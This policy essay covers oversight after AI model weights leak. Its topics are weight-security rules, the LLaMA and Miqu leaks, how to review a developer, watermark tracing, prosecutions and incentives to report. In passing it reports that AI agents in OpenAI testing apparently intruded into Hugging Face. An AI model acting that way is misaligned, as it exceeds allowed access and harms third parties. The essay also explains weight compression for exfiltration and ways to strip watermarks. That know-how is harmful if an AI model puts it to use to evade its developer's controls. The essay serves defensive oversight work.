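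An earlier version of SB 53 would have required yearly audits, but only from 2030, to give the audit industry time to grow, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. The final law dropped the audits, and New York's amendment also removed those in its law's original text. Asking a handful of companies for an inventory of their copies of the weights and a list of who can read them need not wait until 2030, even though auditors are scarce and inspections expose secrets to more people.

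Larger fines would also make self-reporting more reliable. A developer that hides a leak risks a fine of at most $1 million for a first violation in any of the three states, far less than it might lose in customers and investment by admitting the leak. The EU's maximum fine is large enough to deter a big company from hiding one.

### Exemptions for open-weight models

Several of these rules exempt weights that are already public. California's security duty covers only unreleased weights. The EU's code lifts its security commitment once a developer publishes a model's weights, and it also exempts any model less capable than one people can already download. The abandoned export rule had similar exemptions.

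Guarding a file that anyone can download protects nobody, and requiring a small developer to guard a model weaker than one available for free wastes money. A standard based on comparison with open-weight models also adjusts automatically as those models improve, whereas a fixed computing threshold covers more and more ordinary models over time.

The objection to these exemptions is that the security duty ends when a developer publishes a model, even though publication is the most drastic loss of control. If the developer kept the same dangerous model private, it would have to protect it from thieves. Under the EU's code, a single reckless release could also lower the protection required for every weaker closed model. The AI Act, however, still requires developers of open-weight models with systemic risk to assess and reduce those risks, and SB 53 still requires them to publish risk assessments.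 An exemption from weight security makes sense only if these rules are strong enough to establish whether a model is safe to publish.

"Less capable" also needs a careful definition, because general test scores are a poor guide to dangerous abilities. To use the exemption, a developer should have to compare models on each dangerous ability separately and show officials the results.

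## Reviewing a developer after a leak

After a leak, an oversight body has to judge how dangerous the leaked copy is and whether the developer can protect the models it still controls. No US regulator appears to have done this publicly for LLaMA. The closest equivalent was a letter in which two senators asked good questions about Meta's decision to release the model but few about the leak.

### The senators' letter to Meta

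On 6 June 2023, three months after the torrent appeared, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They led the Senate's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. The US Senate (2023) letter contains nine questions and gave Meta nine days to answer. Seven of them concern the release:

| Subject | What the senators asked | What they could have added |
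|---|---|---|
| Prior risk assessment | Did Meta assess the chance and consequences of a leak, and whom did it consult? | Which other models did Meta share in the same way? |
| Vetting | How many researchers got the weights, and how did Meta choose them? | Where is every copy, including those inside Meta? |
| Safeguards | What did Meta do to prevent public spread, and to stop the model from helping criminals? | How long did each download link work, and from which networks? |
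| Tracking | How has Meta followed the model's spread and use? | What do the download logs show? When did Meta learn of the leak, and when did it disable the link? |
| Changes made | What has Meta changed, and did it consider an interface or a sandbox instead of downloads? | Who has tested the changes? |

The other two questions were about whether Meta trains AI on its users' personal data, which had nothing to do with the leak.

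Meta could have answered most of the senators' letter by describing its policies. The senators asked for records of its efforts to track the model, including takedown notices, but not for the logs that would show whether strangers had used a researcher's link. They also did not ask when Meta revoked access, which would have shown whether it was monitoring its own server.

The senators' letter to Meta about the LLaMA leak also gave weak evidence of danger. It noted that ChatGPT refused to write a message from someone posing as a son who needed money, while LLaMA wrote it. This shows that LLaMA lacked safeguards, as base models usually do, but not that it would help a fraudster much. Vipul Ved Prakash, whose company was rebuilding LLaMA's training data, said spammers had far cheaper methods, according to VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*. The policy analyst Adam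 Thierer called the letter a "nasty gram" that put pressure on open-source developers without any formal rule.

Zuckerberg declined to comment to VentureBeat but told Meta's staff that the company was still committed to open science. A week after the letter, Meta was preparing a version of LLaMA for commercial use, according to VentureBeat's *Meta reportedly making LLaMA commercially available despite lawmaker inquiries*. No written reply to the senators seems to be public.

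Meta (2023) came closest to an answer in October, when it submitted a statement to the UK's AI Safety Summit. It promised to limit access to unreleased frontier weights to people whose jobs required it, and to run a programme to detect insider threats. It also said it had tested whether Llama 2 could help with nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber weapons, and called the findings "marginal". The statement's section on securing weights does not mention the LLaMA leak.

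Members of Congress still rely on letters to question a developer after a leak. In April 2026, Representative Josh Gottheimer wrote to Anthropic after source code for Claude Code, its coding agent, leaked for the second time in just over a year. According to Axios' *Gottheimer presses Anthropic on source code leaks* (2026), he asked about Claude's abilities, its potential for misuse and its exposure to further attacks. Anthropic had already described the leak as a packaging mistake caused by human error, "not a security breach". A reviewer should give that label little weight. When the same product leaks twice, it is most useful to find out what the company fixed after the first leak and why the fix did not prevent the second.

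### The order of a fuller review

The review starts by establishing exactly what leaked. If a file has surfaced, the developer can compare its digital fingerprint with those in its inventory. A compressed copy will have a different fingerprint, so the developer also has to compare the weights themselves, which will still be close to the originals. The reviewer should ask whether anything else leaked with the weights, such as optimizer state, safety classifiers or passwords.

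If no file has surfaced, the logs may show only how much data went out. Suppose 300 gigabytes left while an intruder had access to a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. If the intruder could run a compression program on the server, those 300 gigabytes might hold a rough copy of the whole model. They amount to 2.4 trillion bits, or 0.86 bits per parameter. Davis Brown and colleagues, in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, compressed a small model to 1.15 bits per parameter with little loss and to 0.58 with noticeable damage. The developer may underestimate the leak if it compares the 300 gigabytes with a 4-bit copy, which would take up 1.4 terabytes, and concludes that the intruder got about a fifth of the model.

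The developer should disable the download links and accounts that gave the intruder access, end open sessions and replace every password or key the intruder could have seen. It should do this within hours, without waiting for a full account of the loss. A new encryption key protects only copies that the developer encrypts again, so someone who has already taken an encrypted backup can still open it with the old key.

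A rushed response to a leak can destroy evidence. Engineers often wipe and rebuild a compromised machine, so they should first copy its disk and memory. Many systems also delete logs automatically after a few weeks, so the order to preserve them has to reach cloud hosts, contractors and approved recipients as well as the developer. Someone outside the affected team should keep a copy of the logs. If important logs never existed, the reviewer should record that as a separate failure.

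Next, the reviewer identifies which people and programs had access to the weights on the day of the leak, including those with indirect routes as well as those on the permission list. This list may be longer than today's. The reviewer examines the logs before interviewing anyone, in order to ask about particular downloads.

To find out how long detection took, the reviewer needs to know when the copying began, when the first warning sign appeared, when someone noticed it and when the route was closed. A single total wouldn't show which stage was slow. In the Mythos Preview case, for example, Anthropic was quick to respond but slow to notice, and the remedy for that is better monitoring.

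The reviewer then checks every other model protected by the same controls. A stolen administrator's account might give access to ten models even if only one has appeared online. This check can matter more than anything learned about the leaked model, because the developer can still protect the others.

The oversight body should only then decide whether outside access may resume. It may want downloads paused in the meantime, but the pause should have an end date. Without one, the developer will have little reason to finish the investigation, and researchers will lose access needlessly.

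### Reassessing the leaked model

Tests from before the release may understate the danger if they measured the model with its safeguards on and without further training. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends considering the full range of modified versions that other people could make, including by further training, merging the model with another or editing its weights directly. Ordinary tests, which only send the model questions and score its answers, give a lower bound on what the most dangerous version could do.

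OpenAI tried a method for this before it released the weights of its gpt-oss model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the model to be as dangerous as they could. For biology, they rewarded it for doing well on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For hacking, they trained it on security puzzles that required breaking into a system to find a hidden piece of text.

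The altered model still did worse than OpenAI's o3, which was below the company's "High" threshold in both fields. It may have slightly increased what people could do in biology compared with other open-weight models. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights. A developer would have an equally strong interest in a reassuring result after a leak, so someone independent should run the test or at least repeat part of it.

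Few developers have such results ready. As of August 2026, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), there was no other known frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported hostile retraining tests before release. The paper also says that the outcome of such tests depends on choices such as the training method and number of steps. One failed attempt to make a model dangerous is therefore weak evidence that the model is safe. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) offers open-source tools for measuring what a model can do once its safeguards are removed, which would at least make results easier to compare.

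Testers also need a budget that fits the attacker, such as the $1 million that RAND assigns to a crime syndicate.

The cost of running a leaked model depends on how far people can compress it. If a 4-bit copy fits on one eight-chip server that rents for $30 an hour, running it costs $720 a day, or about $22,000 a month. Almost any criminal group could afford that for a short attack. The estimate needs updating as compression improves, and in LLaMA's case those improvements took only weeks.

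The reviewer should compare the leaked model with what anyone can download now, because a model the developer calls "old" may still be dangerous. Mistral described Miqu this way, yet in users' first tests it mostly equalled or beat Mixtral, the company's strongest open-weight model, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*. Two experts interviewed by VentureBeat said that by June 2023 a freely available 40-billion-parameter model from the United Arab Emirates was already better than LLaMA, so the comparison would have been reassuring in that case.

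If the reassessment finds a real advantage for attackers, the developer should warn the people who must defend against it before publishing the details. For a hacking model, these are software makers, security agencies and operators of essential services. They need to know what kinds of flaw the model finds and how cheaply it finds them. The developer can help most by giving them the same model, so they can look for the flaws first.

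Confidentiality agreements can prevent companies from sharing security findings. Some partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which used AI to find security flaws, could not share what they had found with others. In May 2026, Rep. Josh Gottheimer's office announced that Anthropic had loosened these agreements after he wrote to the company (*Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns*, 2026). A developer should settle such terms before a leak, because attacks may begin before lawyers can agree on them.

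### Tracing the source

Developers have used or proposed several ways to find out where a leaked copy came from.

| Method | What it can identify | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Download link tied to a person | The approval that the download used | The leaker can delete the link |
| Miqu's watermark | Unclear | Mistral has not explained how it worked |
| Forensic watermark in the weights | The marked copy, with its time and place of origin | Untested against deliberate removal |

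A download link tied to a person is cheap and easy to understand, but it helps identify the leaker only if they are careless. The person who leaked LLaMA apparently left such a link in the torrent.

Mistral seems to have gone further with Miqu. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* reported that its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called the leaked copy "quantised (and watermarked)". Only a mark that differs between copies can show which copy leaked, and Mensch did not say whether each customer had a different mark or whether the mark led Mistral to the customer's employee who leaked it. "Watermarked" is also ambiguous, since *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes marks in the text that a model writes from marks in the model itself.

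In *Might consider attribution*, a Hugging Face discussion of the leaked copy, one user asked whether rounding the weights had removed the mark. Another replied that Mistral had given partners a version that was already rounded. If so, the leaker may have passed it on with the mark intact. Nobody outside Mistral seems to know whether the mark survived.

Brown and colleagues describe their forensic watermark in much more detail. It is a 128-bit message recording exactly when and where a copy was made, for example at which data centre. To embed it, the developer:

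1. adds spare bits to the message, so that a reader can repair a few errors
2. spreads all the bits over randomly chosen weights in one layer, changing each of those weights slightly
3. shapes the changes so that ordinary further training is unlikely to undo them.

This took a tenth of a second on one Nvidia chip. The researchers then trained the marked model on another 1.2 million tokens. Fewer than 3% of the embedded bits came out wrong, and the spare bits corrected them, so the researchers recovered the message without error.

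The watermark result is promising, but the test was easy. The same researchers used a billion tokens to restore a compressed model with 1.5 billion parameters, about 800 times as many as in the watermark test. They used 50 million tokens for a model with 7 billion parameters, about 40 times as many as in the test. A thief who compressed and restored a stolen model would therefore disturb the watermark far more than the test did. The researchers also say they did not test deliberate attempts to remove it. Two recipients could compare their copies to see which weights differed, and averaging the copies might weaken both watermarks.

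Another approach identifies a copy by rearranging its weights without changing the model's answers. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) reports that such marks survive further training and rounding. However, Brown and colleagues show that an attacker can partly undo some rearrangements by putting the weights into a standard form. The same method might erase some of these marks, though nobody seems to have tried it on them.

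The developer needs the suspect file to read a mark in the weights. It can download a torrent, but it can't get the file from a company that runs a stolen model behind a chat service, as *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) points out. In *EmbTracker* (2026), Zhao, Hu and colleagues avoid this problem by training each recipient's copy to react to a secret input in its own way, so the owner only has to send the input and look at the answer. They identified the right copy almost every time, even after further training, pruning and rounding, but the method typically reduced performance on normal tasks by 1 to 2%. They designed it for organisations that train a model together without pooling their data.

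Tracing works best as a deterrent, when people know about it before they leak anything. Once copies are public, it can't undo the leak, but it can help the developer find the route, question the right recipient and prove that another company is using a stolen model. It identifies only which copy leaked, and a thief may have taken that copy from an innocent researcher. Finding a mark in one torrent also doesn't rule out a second leak that nobody has posted.

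### What takedowns, prosecutions and penalties have achieved

Takedowns have removed convenient copies but have not contained a leak. Meta's notices reached hundreds of GitHub projects but not the torrent. After Claude Code leaked, Anthropic sent GitHub mass takedown requests, and programmers responded by rewriting the code and translating it into other programming languages. According to IANS Research's *Anthropic’s Claude Code Leak Exposes Safety Gaps, Offers a Playbook for Rivals* (2026), this left the program's design effectively public. Takedowns are still worth a few days of a lawyer's time because they make casual downloading harder, but an oversight body should not count them as containment.

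Prosecution can punish a thief, but it is slow. Linwei Ding was convicted about two years after Google discovered his uploads. In August 2026 a judge threw out part of the conviction, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) explains that the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended that the thefts would benefit the Chinese government. Seven counts of trade-secret theft remained.

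Each of those counts carries up to 10 years in prison. On 1 September Ding got one year minus a day and had to repay nearly $190,000, as Miller reported in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). An insider at a US defence contractor who sold hacking tools to a Russian broker got more than seven years, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former General Manager of US Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. The cases differ too much to show that courts take AI secrets less seriously, but Ding's sentence is unlikely to deter an engineer who has a multimillion-dollar offer.

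In October the US government also sanctioned five Chinese companies and investment entities linked to Ding, including the start-up Ding founded (IANS, *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft*, 2026). Sanctions can make stolen technology harder to profit from, but these came almost three years after Google's discovery, by which time a frontier model would have been obsolete. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

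There seems to be no public case of a developer collecting a contractual penalty over leaked weights, and neither Meta nor Mistral has announced one. A university laboratory could not pay for the damage from a dangerous model. Contracts are more useful for requiring recipients to keep logs, report problems within a day and let the developer inspect their systems. A research group probably worries more about losing access to the next model than about a fine it could not pay.

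### A worked case

Suppose a developer has sent copies of a closed model to 12 outside laboratories. The model has a trillion parameters and takes up a terabyte. A hobbyist then reports that a model in a 500-gigabyte torrent gives answers much like those of the developer's chatbot.

By noon, engineers have compared the torrent's weights with the original and confirmed that it is a complete copy at 4 bits per parameter. Its forensic watermark matches the seventh laboratory's. The developer suspends all downloads, replaces the laboratories' login details and orders everyone to preserve logs. It sends the oversight body a confidential report that evening.

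On Wednesday the logs show that someone downloaded the model twice with the seventh laboratory's login. The first download, 60 days earlier, came from the laboratory's own network. The second, 20 days earlier, came from an unfamiliar address and took 90 minutes. Both copies carry the same watermark because the developer assigned a mark to each recipient, not to each download. Based on the watermark alone, the laboratory's staff would have been suspected. The logs suggest that the login was stolen, and a student's laptop turns out to contain password-stealing software.

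The developer's monitoring never flagged the second download, so the developer found out only after 20 days, and only because of a stranger. The same server holds two other models. Complete logs for one show no unexpected downloads. The other is an unreleased successor to the leaked model, and its logs go back only 14 days, which leaves six of the 20 days unaccounted for.

Over the next two weeks, independent testers remove the leaked model's safeguards and train it further on hacking tasks. They find that it is about four months ahead of the best open-weight models. The developer warns software makers and gives them free access to the model.

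On day 21 the oversight body makes a separate decision for each model:

| Model | Decision | Evidence behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked model | Access resumes | Attackers already have it, so keeping it from vetted researchers protects nobody |
| Second model, with complete logs | Access resumes with conditions | Nobody took it, but the login system failed and the alarm did not work |
| Successor, with missing logs | All outside access suspended | Someone may have taken it, and it would do more harm than the leaked model |

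Researchers may work on the second model only in a secure remote environment until testers have tried and failed to download a decoy with a stolen login. Downloads could have resumed without this condition if the leak had involved a flaw that the developer could fully explain and had already fixed, and if the developer's own alarm had detected the copying.

The suspension could end if separate network records show how much data left the server during the missing six days. The successor is probably safe if less than a few gigabytes went out, but if a terabyte did, the developer should assume that someone has the model and start warning defenders. Altered logs or a false statement to the reviewer would justify extending the suspension to every model on the server, because the oversight body could no longer rely on the developer's evidence. Few current laws clearly allow officials to impose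 these decisions, so officials outside the EU would probably need the developer's agreement.

### How to avoid punishing honest reports

A developer that expects a report to cost it more than silence has a reason to stay silent. Suppose reporting a leak would cost it $40 million in lost business and new security measures, and a hidden leak has a one-in-four chance of coming out. If it does come out, the developer pays the same $40 million plus a fine. Hiding the leak is cheaper on average unless the fine is more than $120 million:

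0.25 × ($40 million + $120 million) = $40 million.

If the oversight body could halve the cost of reporting voluntarily, the fine would only need to exceed $40 million. Even that is far above the $1 million that a US state can charge for a first violation, so lowering the cost of reporting matters at least as much as raising fines.

The oversight body could promise not to fine a developer for the leak itself if the developer reports it promptly, hands over complete logs and had not ignored earlier warnings. It should keep the first report confidential and reserve heavy penalties for hiding leaks, deleting evidence and making false statements. Safety conditions should depend on what went wrong, regardless of who reported it. Otherwise, a developer could keep an unsafe system running by reporting the leak itself.

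Other officials may not feel bound by such a promise. In November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI over alleged unsafe testing, including an intrusion into Hugging Face that OpenAI had described publicly in July, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* (2026). There is no sign that OpenAI's openness caused the lawsuit, but other companies' lawyers will have noticed that the lawsuit followed the disclosure. To be useful, the promise would therefore have to be written into law and bind the attorney general too.

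Individuals should have the same protection. An engineer who admits leaving a backup unprotected gives the company a chance to fix it, and a company that dismisses the engineer will hear about fewer mistakes. A stranger's tip ended the unauthorised use of Mythos Preview, so developers should also publish an address for tips from outsiders. They should promise not to sue anyone who reports a leaked copy or a working link and does not pass it on.
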